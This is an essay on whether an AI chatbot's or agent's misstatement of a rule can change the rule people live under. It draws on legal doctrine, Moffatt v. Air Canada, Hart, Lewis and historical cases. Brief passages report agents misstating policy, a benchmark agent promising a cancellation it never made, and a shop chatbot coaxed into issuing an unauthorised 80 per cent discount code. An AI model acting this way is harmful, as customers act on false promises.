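# When an AI System's Misstatement of a Rule Changes the Rule People Live Under

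## What does it mean for a misstatement to rewrite a rule?

An AI intermediary is an AI system that tells people what the rules they are subject to require. An airline's website chatbot does this for fares and refunds, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT does it for a tenant who pastes in a lease and asks about the deposit. When *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) surveyed federal tools of this kind, Emma, the US immigration agency's virtual assistant, had handled more than 35 million inquiries from over 11 million users. People also take legal problems to general chatbots. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports that since ChatGPT came out, the number of people filing US federal civil cases without a lawyer has been over 50 per cent above earlier averages. Over the same period, AI companies let their chatbots handle requests that the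 chatbots used to refer to experts. The timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused the increase.

A misstatement is a statement that gets a written rule's content wrong, intentionally or not, including by leaving out an exception. It is distinct from both the written rule and the effective rule. The written rule is the rule as its maker adopted it, whether in a statute, a company policy, a contract term, or the instructions a developer (the company that trains a model) gives the model. The effective rule is what the courts, officials and businesses a person deals with will actually require, allow or refuse.

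Suppose a shop's written policy lets customers return goods within 30 days, but the AI assistant on its website tells some customers they have 60 days and others 14. The shop is the deployer because it put the assistant there. The 60-day answer is a permissive misstatement, because it offers more than the written rule gives, and the 14-day answer is over-strict. Only the rule-maker, the body with authority to adopt or amend the rule, can change the written policy, and here that is the shop's management. The assistant can therefore "rewrite" the rule only in one of two other senses. Either the effective rule changes, because the shop starts giving refunds on day 45 or a judge orders one, or customers end up where a different rule would have put them, even though the shop's practice hasn't changed.

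Real institutions misstate rules both in people's favor and against them. The US tax agency, the IRS, has a question-and-answer tool on its website called the Interactive Tax Assistant. Blank and Osofsky tested it with the case of a car salesman who wants to deduct the cost of an MBA, and it answered with an unqualified yes, although taxpayers have both won and lost on this point in court. Other answers left out exceptions that would have helped the taxpayer. *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) gave its name to this pattern, in which the government presents the law as clear and simple without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to make it simpler.

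### Three ways an answer can matter

A court or a statute can give an AI system's misstatement legal effect. Say a store accepts returns for 30 days, but its AI system tells a customer "60 days". The customer leaves a new kettle in its box through a house move and brings it back on day 45, and the clerk refuses the refund. Whether a court will help depends largely on reliance, which means acting, or failing to act, because one believed a statement. Here the customer relied on the answer by letting the 30-day deadline pass.

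Estoppel is a legal bar on going back on a statement after someone has reasonably relied on it and been harmed as a result. IRMI's *equitable estoppel*, an entry in an insurance reference work, gives the example of an insurer that indicates it will pay, persuades the policyholder not to sue, and then denies the claim because the policy's one-year limit for suing has run out. In the shop's case, estoppel would stop the management from invoking its 30-day limit.

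Apparent authority is the power someone has to bind an organisation because the organisation made them seem authorised. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a digest of US agency law, an outsider's belief in that authority must be reasonable and must trace back to something the organisation did. For the shop, that might be putting the assistant in a window marked "Customer service". Under the same text, taking away an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority. It lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe in it, so an internal memo would not be enough to end it.

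Negligent misrepresentation makes a careless speaker liable for losses that follow from reasonable reliance on a false statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger's claim over an airline chatbot, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal listed what a claimant must show: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance, and resulting damage. A successful claimant receives money for the loss, without the court or tribunal having to treat the policy as if it had offered 60 days.

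Legitimate expectation is a public law doctrine that can hold an authority, such as a council or a tax office, to an assurance it gave. It doesn't apply to a shop. According to ICLR's *Legitimate expectation*, a glossary entry from a publisher of law reports, the assurance must be unambiguous and unqualified. Having relied on the assurance helps the claimant but isn't essential.

A legislature can also give such statements legal effect in advance. Section 50 of the UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* makes what a trader tells a consumer about the trader or the service a term of a contract for services, if the consumer took it into account when entering the contract or in a later decision about the service. The government's explanatory notes to the Act give the example of a customer who picks a window fitter because the fitter promised to finish the wooden frames fully. If the fitter only primes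 the frames and leaves the painting to the customer, the fitter has not kept the promise. The trader can avoid being bound by qualifying the statement on the same occasion. Because the section covers services, it could apply to a wrong answer about the shop's repair service but not to one about the return period for a kettle.

This kind of legal effect is narrow. If the customer with the kettle wins, the effective rule for that customer and that kettle becomes 60 days, or its cash value, and the matter is closed once any appeals are over. Everyone else still has 30 days, and a second customer with the same screenshot would have to prove reliance separately. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) records that the tribunal in the Air Canada case ordered the airline to pay one passenger about C$812. While still refusing the refund, the airline had already said it would update the chatbot, which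 is nearly the opposite of adopting the chatbot's version of the rule.

Regulators push in the same direction. New Zealand's Commerce Commission has warned that a business can be liable under the Fair Trading Act if its chatbot promises a refund policy it doesn't offer. The maximum penalty for a business is $600,000, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). A fine punishes the false promise but doesn't give any customer the 60 days, and it would probably lead the shop to correct the assistant so that it states 30.

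Reliance on a misstatement can also change the rule a person lives under without any court being involved. A customer who reads "14 days" and finds the kettle leaking on day 20 may simply throw it out. The effective rule hasn't changed, since the clerk would have paid if the customer had gone in that afternoon. But the customer has lived under a 14-day rule, and after day 30 the loss is hard to undo. Blank and Osofsky argue that official explanations of the law are "practically binding" in this way for most members of the public, who have no lawyer to check the underlying sources. *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, by the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky, gives a reason to expect more of this from conversational tools: nobody thinks a printed publication was written just for them, but a chatty answer to one's own question can pass for personal advice. Lawsky's argument is about how people read,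 and the size of the effect would have to be measured separately.

A permissive misstatement can also hurt people who rely on it. If the clerk refuses the day-45 return and the customer gives up, the customer has lost the 30 days that the written policy gave, because they trusted the wrong answer and waited. The consequences can be worse in immigration law. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* describes people who missed deadlines for legal residency, or faced deportation, after relying on unverified advice from nonlawyers. The advisers were not chatbots, but the mechanism would be the same. People were harmed because they acted on the wrong version of the rule while officials applied the written one.

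A misstatement affects the most people when staff and officials adopt it. The shop's clerks may consult the same assistant as the customers, see "60 days" and pay out on day 45 without anyone deciding to change the policy. The effective rule has then changed for everyone who comes to that counter, including customers who never spoke to the assistant, and it stays changed until someone with authority compares the refunds with the policy. Staff and the public can easily come to rely on the same source. In 2008 the IRS built a question-and-answer system for its telephone staff, who read its answers out to callers, and two years later it announced a version for the public. A taxpayer who phones to check the website's answer may hear the same answer. An auditor still applies the tax code, so the shared source doesn't by itself change what anyone owes. If the shop's managers tire of the arguments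 and amend the policy to 60 days, the written rule changes too, though by their own decision.

### Who is speaking

Much depends on whose system gave the answer. Legal doctrines apply most readily when a business's chatbot describes the business's own rules, because the business chose the chatbot and put its name on it. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) treats a UK business as responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent.

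The legal position is different for a government bot, though it may look much the same on the screen. If the salesman relies on the tax assistant's answer to deduct his MBA and is audited, the answer does not bind the IRS, Blank and Osofsky explain. The tool is also not on the exclusive list of authorities that can support a "reasonable basis" defence against a negligence penalty. Disclaimers are common too. New York City's business chatbot carried one while advising companies to break the law, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

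A general assistant may also misstate someone else's rules. If ChatGPT gives the shop's return period as 60 days, the shop did nothing to make ChatGPT look authorised. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for US juries, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Liability may fall on the company behind the assistant instead. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, describe a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. But a judgment against Google wouldn't oblige the shop to take the kettle back. Although the customer will usually have no claim against the shop, the misstatement can still affect what happens if the customer relies on it or the shop's staff use the same assistant.

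An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, may apply a rule without ever describing it to anyone. Suppose the shop's refund agent works from its own summary of the policy, which wrongly says "14 days". If the agent rejects a return on day 20, the wrong version is the effective rule for that customer unless a human steps in. The Competition and Markets Authority's guidance describes a very similar case, in which a refund agent doesn't always take account of a shop's extended returns policy. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that keep memories of past work, includes a case where the agent is too permissive. It generalises remembered "7-day no-reason" returns to used or damaged goods, ignoring the policy's restrictions on condition.

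### What kind of mistake

The example in *MemEvoBench* is a dropped exception, which is probably the hardest error to notice because the answer is true for most people who receive it. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) reports a talk in which Osofsky said that government tools can give an answer that is right for most users but wrong in a particular circumstance. Leaving out an exception makes the stated rule too permissive if, for example, the shop's 30 days don't apply to opened software, and too strict if faulty goods get longer than 30 days.

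An invented rule has no source. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) analyses a simulated airline conversation in which the agent said that customers can add travel insurance only at the time of booking. The airline's policy contains no such restriction, so someone who checks it can catch the error quickly.

An outdated version is harder to catch, because it was once correct. Osofsky found that changes in statutes and regulations don't always reach the technology teams who maintain the government's automated tools. If the shop's policy allowed 60 days until last spring, a long-serving clerk may well confirm the assistant's answer from memory. In a wrong-jurisdiction error, the policy is genuine and current but applies somewhere else. If the shop has branches in two countries, with 60 days in one and 30 in the other, the assistant might quote one country's policy to a customer in the other.

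*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) classifies both fabricated rules and outdated information as factual hallucination, and has a separate category for answers that misuse retrieved text. These categories suit engineers repairing a bot, but distinguishing an invented rule from an expired one helps when working out whether a customer's belief was reasonable or whether staff would have spotted the mistake.

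### Most misstatements change nothing

A misstatement of a rule can have no effect. A customer who reads "60 days" and returns the kettle on day 10 gets the refund that the written policy already gave, as does one who reads "14 days" and returns it on day 9. Many others will check the policy, ask a clerk who knows it, or never buy anything. Even a large error can have no effect. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts a social media post about a small UK business whose chatbot, after an hour of coaxing, issued a customer a code for 80 per cent off. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds and paid a deposit. The owner cancelled the order, returned the deposit and explained that the code was invalid. On that account, the customer got no discount and the shop's prices did not change.

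The simulated airline conversation shows why a finding that "nothing happened" also needs checking. The agent also offered to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and to issue a $100 certificate. It never carried out the cancellation, and the benchmark gave it full marks because the booking database was unchanged. A real traveller would have left believing that the booking was cancelled and the certificate was coming, and might have bought another flight as a result.

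The claim that a misstatement rewrote a rule has to be proved case by case. For the shop, the proof could be a judgment that held the management to 60 days, a customer who missed a refund because of the 14-day answer, or a series of receipts showing that the clerks now give refunds on day 45. A log of the assistant's wrong answers would not be enough.

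## Can a wrong statement of a rule become the rule?

Suppose the customer with the kettle sues the shop, and the judge misreads the policy and holds that it always allowed 60 days. If no appeal remains, the judgment has finality, which means the shop must pay even though the judgment is mistaken. Philosophers of law have long disagreed about whether it still makes sense to call a final judgment mistaken.

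Benjamin Hoadly, an English bishop, took the sceptical side in a 1717 sermon to George I, saying that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the real lawgiver, not the person who first wrote or spoke it. On that view, the judge has made a 60-day rule rather than misread a 30-day one.

### The scorer and the scoring rule

H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known reply in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He first concedes that once a supreme court has ruled, saying the court was wrong changes nobody's rights or duties. A legislature can override the ruling, but it has to pass a law to do so, which shows how little the criticism achieves by itself.

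Hart then imagines a game without an official scorer, in which the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule as well as they can, and mostly agree. Later they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, whatever the players' own tallies. "The score is what the scorer says it is" correctly describes who settles the score, but it isn't the rule for scoring. That rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A careless, drunk or dishonest scorer gets it wrong, even though the ruling is final. Appeals don't remove the problem, because the last person to hear one can also make a mistake.

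Hart describes a game called "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer can't be right or wrong, so a player who calls out a score can only be guessing what the scorer will say. In cricket, a player who says "that wasn't a run" is applying the same rule that the scorer has a duty to apply. Judges have the same kind of duty as the cricket scorer, so a judge who opens the shop's policy to find the return period is looking for the rule to apply, not trying to predict their own judgment.

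Hart accepted that one game can turn into the other. Isolated wrong rulings don't change cricket, but if they become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule, and the players go on accepting the results, they are now playing scorer's discretion. Hart didn't say how frequent the wrong rulings must be, but he did say that a rule binds judges only if they generally comply with it and the great majority treat any departure as wrong, even if the result has to stand. An outsider can check whether people treat departures as wrong. If a clerk refunds a kettle on day 45 and the manager says the clerk should have refused, the shop still has a 30-day rule. If clerks pay refunds on day 45 every week and nobody in the shop would call it a mistake, the shop's rule is now 60 days and the document is out of date.

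Hoadly's view is more plausible for courts than for cricket scorers, for two reasons that Hart himself gave. Later courts follow earlier judgments as precedents, but scorers don't follow earlier scorers' mistakes. General words also have what he called "open texture", meaning that they don't settle every case. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Whoever decides the unclear case has to choose, because the rule doesn't already give a correct answer. The term "30 days" leaves very little room for such a choice. *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, a scholarly reading of the chapter, stresses that Hart never denied that judges have this discretion, only that it turns judging into scorer's discretion.

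An AI intermediary's answer about the return period has no more authority than a player's own tally, which gives way to the official score when the two disagree. But people apply most rules with no scorer present. A landlord and a tenant who disagree about a deposit usually settle it between themselves, as players did before they had an official scorer. If both ask the same chatbot and get the same wrong answer, they will agree on the wrong amount without going to court.

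### Describing a rule and issuing one

The chatbot's answer looks like a description of the rule, but some sentences of that form do more than describe. J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that saying "I name this ship" names the ship rather than reporting that it is being named, if the right person says it in the right circumstances. If a passer-by says it, the act misfires and the ship has no new name.

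The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright drew the matching distinction for rules in *Norm and Action* (1963), between a norm and a statement that the norm exists. The same words can serve for both. A shop's manager can grant a customer 60 days by saying "You may bring it back within 60 days." Another customer who says the same thing is only reporting the policy, and reporting it wrongly. The manager's statement can't be false in the same way, because making it creates the permission.

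In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) explained how a wrong statement of a rule can become the rule. He argued that a conversation has a "score" at every stage, which includes what the speakers take for granted, which acts are permissible, and which cat "the cat" refers to. The truth of the next remark depends on the score, but the remark can also change the score. In one of his examples, a master controls a slave by speaking, and at each moment there is a boundary between what the slave may and may not do. If the master says that something outside the boundary is permissible, the boundary immediately moves to make the statement true. It can also move inward when the master forbids something. Lewis called this a rule of accommodation, and added that it holds only other things being equal and within certain limits.

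Baseball has no rule that changes the count to fit what a player does. A batter who walks to first base after three balls is acting as if there had been four, but the count is still three. Similarly, misstating a shop's returns policy doesn't change it, unless the person who misstates it has the authority to change it.

Some accommodation needs no authority. Someone who says "All Fred's children are asleep" takes it for granted that Fred has children, and in Lewis's account this becomes common ground as soon as they say it, if nobody objects. Suppose a shop's chatbot writes, "Since you're still inside the 60-day window, pack the kettle in its original box." The remark assumes a 60-day window without claiming to grant one or to state the policy. A customer who doesn't question it will probably plan around 60 days, and 60 days is common ground for the rest of the conversation, although the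 shop's policy is still 30. Accommodation may help to explain why people accept an assumed misstatement that they would have questioned if it had been stated outright, but it can't explain how the shop could come to owe anything.

In *Lewisian Scorekeeping and the Future*, Ball (2018) argues that on this theory what a speaker says depends partly on how the conversation goes afterwards. If the customer immediately asks where the policy says 60, the 60 days may never become common ground. An email from the shop a month later can correct the belief, but by then the customer has acted on it.

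A chatbot has only the standing that someone with authority has given it. If the shop connects its assistant to the refund system and authorises it to approve late returns, the assistant's "approved" gives permission, much as a clerk's would. If the shop authorises it only to answer questions, "you have 60 days" is just a report of the policy. The customer sees similar words in both cases, and the law of apparent authority deals with the difference between the authority the assistant seems to have and the authority it was given. ChatGPT has no standing over this shop's policy, however confident its answer.

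Lewis also described a view close to Hoadly's, on which the score is by definition whatever some scoreboard shows, which might be the one with the lights or the one in the head umpire's head. On this view, the official rules are generalisations, with exceptions, about what makes the board change. The board can't be wrong, although it may fail to match the play in the usual way, and someone may deserve the blame. Lewis declined to say which account fits real baseball. In the shop, each account fits a different rule. The written rule works like Hart's scoring rule, and a till that pays out on day 45 breaches it. The effective rule is what the till will pay, which is closer to the scoreboard.

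### When the law protects a mistake

The legal maxim *communis error facit jus* (common error makes law) appears to allow a mistake to become law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Communis Error Facit Jus*, a generally accepted belief about a legal issue is the law under this maxim until someone discovers the error. The entry adds that US courts today don't much favour the maxim.

The maxim owes much to a story in the Digest, the sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writings. Barbarius Philippus, a runaway slave, hid his status and won office at Rome as a praetor, a senior magistrate who ran courts and issued edicts. The jurist Ulpian asked whether his decrees were all void, and thought it more humane to let them stand for the sake of the people who had brought cases to him. Ulpian also reasoned that the Roman people had the power to give a slave this office, and would have freed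 Barbarius if they had known he was a slave.

*Representation and Ostensible Authority in Medieval Learned Law* (Rossi, 2019) describes how medieval lawyers argued for centuries over exactly what this decided. Raphael Fulgosius, an Italian jurist who died in 1420, held that Barbarius remained a slave and that only his official acts were valid. On his view, the mistake protected the litigants but did not change the rule about who could be praetor. Hart took the same position on the scorer more than five centuries later.

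The jurists also disagreed about what was needed, besides a common error, to uphold the acts. Guillaume de Cunh required a public benefit from upholding them and an appointment by a superior authority. On his view, if someone posed as a notary without any authorisation, every document he drafted was void, even if there were hundreds and everyone believed in them. Pierre de Belleperche and Cynus da Pistoia thought that the common error and the public benefit were enough. Rossi shows that many later writers sided with the stricter view and required at least a "coloured title", an appointment that was regular in form but defective because of some hidden fact about the person. If millions of people wrongly believe a chatbot, it resembles the false notary, and it would fail de Cunh's test but might pass the looser one.

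Other jurists rejected the maxim that common error makes law. The Dutch jurist Arnoldus Vinnius called it ridiculous to infer the maxim from the Roman texts. In the case he was discussing, a slave whom everyone thought free had witnessed a will. The emperors' authority had made the law there, on the basis of a mistaken belief. Hugues Doneau, in a 1611 abridgement of his commentaries, said that the common error was to think that common error makes law.

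Rossi concludes that the modern theory of the de facto officer came from a misunderstanding of Baldus de Ubaldis. In the fourteenth century, Baldus built a careful argument about when an office can act validly through someone who has no right to hold it. Later writers lost track of his reasoning and kept a simplified slogan. If Rossi is right, the doctrine that protects official mistakes is itself partly the result of lawyers repeating a wrong version of a rule.

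Under the modern de facto officer doctrine, an official's acts are valid for the public who dealt with them, even if the official's appointment was defective. American courts have limited the doctrine. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that nobody can be a de facto officer of an office that does not legally exist. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), it held that a person who challenges a judge's appointment in time is entitled to a ruling on the challenge. Huldrych Zasius took a similar position in the sixteenth century, holding that an official's acts stand only if they were done before the defect came to light.

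None of this would turn a chatbot's "60 days" into law. A chatbot that answers questions holds no office, and the doctrine excuses mistakes about who may decide, not mistakes about what the rule says. The doctrine might matter if an agency had let an AI system make decisions under a delegation that later proved invalid. A court would then have to decide whether those decisions remain valid.

### How a custom gets started

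A mistake about the law also seems able to become law through custom, without any official's involvement. In international law, a practice becomes binding custom when states follow it consistently and believe that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. But the first states to follow the practice with that belief were wrong, because the law did not yet require it. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen recognized the problem that new customary law appears to depend on mistakes about existing law.

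John Finnis answered in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) that the belief need not be about existing law. It can consist of two practical judgments, that it would be good to have a common, binding rule in this area and that this particular pattern of conduct would be suitable if people generally adopted it. Both can be true before any rule exists. Once enough states act on these judgments and the rest acquiesce, the practice can become authoritative, because states have reason to want a way of making common rules without a legislature.

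Finnis shows that custom can begin without a mistake, though some customs may well have begun with one. His account still gives a useful test for a practice that grows out of a chatbot's wrong answers. Suppose tenants in a town give two months' notice because an assistant told them the law requires it, when it requires only one. They hold no view about which notice period would be best. They think they are obeying a rule, and most of them would presumably stop if they learned the truth. On Finnis's account, this is a widespread error and not yet a custom. It could become one if landlords and tenants found out and kept to two months anyway because everyone had come to plan around it. Even then, in most modern legal systems, a custom can't override a statute.

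### Employment at will

Three episodes from American law show how far a contested restatement can go toward becoming the rule. Repetition, adoption by someone with authority, and the lack of a timely correction all contributed, to very different degrees.

In 1877 the lawyer Horace Wood published a treatise on the law of master and servant. He wrote that under an inflexible American rule, a hiring for no stated period is presumed to be at will, so either side can end it at any time. The traditional English presumption, recorded by Blackstone, was that such a hiring lasted a year, and American courts had been less uniform than Wood suggested. Jay Feinman, in *The Development of the Employment at Will Rule* (1976), checked the four American cases Wood cited and concluded that none supported the rule. By then the rule had long been standard. New York's highest court had relied on Wood in *Martin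 v. New York Life Insurance Company* (1895), and other courts had cited the treatise, New York decisions or each other.

Later scholars challenged both parts of this account. Mayer Freed and Daniel Polsby argued in 1990 that the cases Wood cited supported him better than critics had claimed. Andrew Morriss, in a 1994 study of when each state adopted the rule, found that courts in several states had reached it before the treatise or without relying on it. California's Civil Code of 1872 already allowed either party to end an employment with no specified term. Wood may therefore have overstated a rule that was already spreading, and his book may have sped its adoption without causing it.

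Even if Feinman was right about the citations, Wood's sentence could still become correct, because no statute set the rule. It belonged to the common law, which judges declare in their decisions. A treatise writer could not change New York law, but the New York Court of Appeals could, and once that court adopted the sentence, the weakness of the footnote no longer mattered. The same worry now applies to court orders that rest on cases AI systems invented. Legislatures could have reversed the at-will rule at any time but mostly chose not to. The exception was Montana, which in 1987 passed a statute that generally requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period.

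### A headnote about corporations

*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) was a dispute over railroad taxes. The railroad argued, among other things, that it was a "person" with a right to equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroad on the narrower ground that state officials had assessed fences they had no power to assess, and its opinion did not decide whether the railroad was such a person. But the published report opens with a headnote, a summary by the Court's reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, stating that corporations are persons under the equal protection clause.

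Davis based this on an announcement Chief Justice Morrison Waite made before oral argument, that the Court didn't want to hear argument on the question because all the justices thought the clause applied to these corporations. Davis wrote to Waite to check his note of the remark. According to C. Peter Magrath's 1963 biography of Waite, the Chief Justice replied that the note was accurate enough, and left it to Davis whether to mention the matter, since the Court had avoided the constitutional question in its decision. The headnote was right about what the justices believed but misleading about what the case had decided, which is the part that binds later courts.

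A headnote has no legal force, as the Court said in another case in 1906. By then, though, the Court had stated the point in its own opinions. Justice Stephen Field, who had been arguing for corporate rights for years, wrote in 1888 that a private corporation is certainly a "person" under the amendment, and the next year the Court cited *Santa Clara* as authority for it. Some popular accounts, such as Thom Hartmann's *Unequal Protection* (2002), give the reporter the main role. Adam Winkler's *We the Corporations* (2018) gives Field a much larger part. Field's role seems more important, since a justice writing for the Court can set precedent and a reporter can't. Morton Horwitz argued in 1985 that later lawyers also read a grander theory of the corporation into the case than anyone had held in 1886.

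The headnote did give the Court something to cite instead of giving reasons. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas objected in dissents in 1938 and 1949. By then, half a century of decisions had relied on the rule, and the Court kept it.

### The clause that dropped out in 1874

In 1871 Congress passed a civil rights statute, now known as Section 1983, that lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The original text included a clause that made officials liable despite any state law, regulation or custom to the contrary. Three years later Congress gathered all federal statutes into one code, the Revised Statutes, which omitted the clause.

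The law professor Alexander Reinert drew attention to the clause in *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation* (2023). Qualified immunity is a defence that the Supreme Court took from state common law and read into Section 1983 in *Pierson v. Ray* (1967). It now shields officials unless they violate clearly established law. Reinert argues that the lost clause had expressly ruled out such defences, that the people who prepared the revision had no authority to change the law's substance, and that nobody ever corrected the omission. But he concedes that the clause is not formally part of current law.

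The concession matters because Congress enacted the Revised Statutes and repealed the earlier statutes, so the shorter text became the written rule, mistake included. William Baude explains this in *Codifiers' Errors and 42 U.S.C. 1983*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He also points to a second change in the same section. In 1871 it covered only rights under the Constitution. The 1874 version says "the Constitution and laws", and Congress seems to have added the last two words by accident. In *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced them as written, which let people sue over violations of federal statutes too. Baude argues that if courts enforce words added by mistake, they should presumably also ignore words that were dropped by mistake.

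Jaicomo and Nelson (2026), two lawyers who campaign against official immunities, argue in *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity* that the omission did not change the law. They say the three revisers cut the clause on purpose to save space. One congressman described the job as condensing seventeen volumes into one. Legislatures of the period added such clauses for emphasis, because courts tended to read new statutes as leaving older law in place, and state codifiers often removed them. Congress spent a year undoing revisions that might have altered the law but left this one alone. In 1968 the Supreme Court called the loss of a nearly identical clause from a neighbouring section "immaterial". Jaicomo and Nelson conclude that "every person" who violates these rights "shall be liable" still means what it meant in 1871, and that the Court erred in 1967 by ignoring the text that remained.

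Because such conflicts are common, other scholars want a general rule for resolving them. *Interpreting Code* (2024) describes how federal codifiers move provisions, insert headings and even draft new provisions while restating the law. *A Textualist Response to Two Texts* (Sullivan, 2025) proposes a canon of interpretation for cases where an enacted code differs from the original statute, and concludes that the canon would require courts to abolish qualified immunity.

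The missing clause probably did not cause qualified immunity. Jaicomo and Nelson count at least eleven Supreme Court majority opinions that quote or discuss the clause, and the petitioners' brief in *Pierson* cited it. The justices could have read the original text in 1967 and created the defence anyway. The accidental "and laws" is a better example of a wrong restatement changing people's rights, because the Court in *Thiboutot* relied on those words.

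The omission had this effect because Congress voted in 1874 to enact the text with the clause missing. Congress has enacted some titles of today's United States Code as law but not others, and Reinert notes that where an unenacted title conflicts with the statute Congress originally passed, the original controls. A codifier who dropped a clause from an unenacted title would therefore mislead readers without changing the law. After complaints about errors in the 1874 text, a corrected edition followed in 1878, but it left the clause out again.

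Correction is much harder now. In a case brought by a prisoner after a barn roof fell on him, Judge Don Willett of the federal appeals court in New Orleans wrote in 2023 that the lost text calls qualified immunity into question. He applied the defence anyway because Supreme Court precedent left the appeals court no choice, the ABA Journal's *Is qualified immunity based on scrivener's error?* reports.

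## When must a company honour what its chatbot said?

If a company has to honour its chatbot's wrong answer, it is because of ordinary private law, which judges developed for careless statements by shop assistants, agents and bankers. The answer has no backing from a legislature or a line of precedent.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are lower fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still get the lower fare if they sent in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement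 fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada ruled out requests made after the journey.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. The airline refused the refund. In February 2023, one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link. Moffatt had first asked for the refund on 17 November, the day before the flight home, so the request for that leg may have been on time even under the rule on the linked page. The tribunal didn't address this.

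Moffatt had no lawyer and never named a legal claim. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation and worked through its five elements on the written evidence. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service. The chatbot's statement was inaccurate. The airline had been careless, because it couldn't explain why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable for much the same reason. Rivers also accepted that the reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

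According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Rivers wrote that this was "in effect" a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it a remarkable submission, and held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. News reports often attribute the separate-entity claim to Air Canada, but it was Rivers's reading of the airline's argument.

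The ruling is weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests. This small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It didn't say what kind of chatbot it used, and its only answer to the claim that it had been careless was that customers could find the right information elsewhere on the site. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot carefully might do better.

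Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that contains an airline's contract terms, but never produced the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. Another airline could easily file the text, but a clause that only bars passengers from claiming the fare afterwards would not defeat the claim, because Moffatt complained that the airline had misdescribed that rule. The airline would need a clause limiting its liability for wrong statements, and a court willing to enforce it against a consumer.

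### The award

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misstatement. He took the loss to be the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights were worth. He valued the flights at the bereavement fare, which an Air Canada employee had put at about C$380 each way in a phone call on the day of the death. The airline offered no other figure, so Rivers inferred that it had none that would help its case. He then added the charges and taxes.

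His totals contain two slips of ten dollars each. Adding up the decision's own figures gives the following, in Canadian dollars:

| | Fare paid | Bereavement fare |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | 695.00 + 62.12 + 37.86 = 794.98 | 380.00 + 62.12 + 22.11 = 464.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | 681.00 + 67.12 + 97.26 = 845.38 | 380.00 + 67.12 + 58.13 = 505.25 |
| Recalculated total | 1,640.36 | 969.48 |
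| Total in the decision | 1,630.36 | 979.48 |

The recalculated difference is C$670.88, but Rivers ordered C$650.88. The decision does not include the recalculation. Moffatt had added up the fares correctly and claimed C$880.36, assuming that C$380 covered everything. Rivers made the first error by changing this to C$870.36. The order is final, so unless the tribunal amends it, Air Canada owes the mistaken C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

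The tribunal awarded damages and did not amend the fare policy.

Rivers aimed to put the claimant where they would have been if nobody had made the statement, as is usual for negligent misrepresentation. For a broken contract, courts normally put the claimant where they would have been if the promise had been kept. The two approaches gave almost the same result in Moffatt's case, but only because of how Rivers valued the flights. He had accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have gone at the full fare. A stricter judge might have said that a last-minute seat was worth the full fare, since everyone else had to pay that price, so Moffatt had lost nothing. Rivers used the bereavement fare as the market value, which gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described.

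The difference matters more for the customer whose kettle the clerk refused on day 45. If the kettle cost £40 and the shop had promised 60-day returns as part of the sale, it owes the customer £40 for the returned kettle. In a misrepresentation claim, the court has to ask what the customer would have done after a correct answer. A customer who would have returned the kettle on day 25 has lost a refund, but one who only began to dislike it on day 40 has lost nothing, because they would have been too late to return it even with the correct answer.

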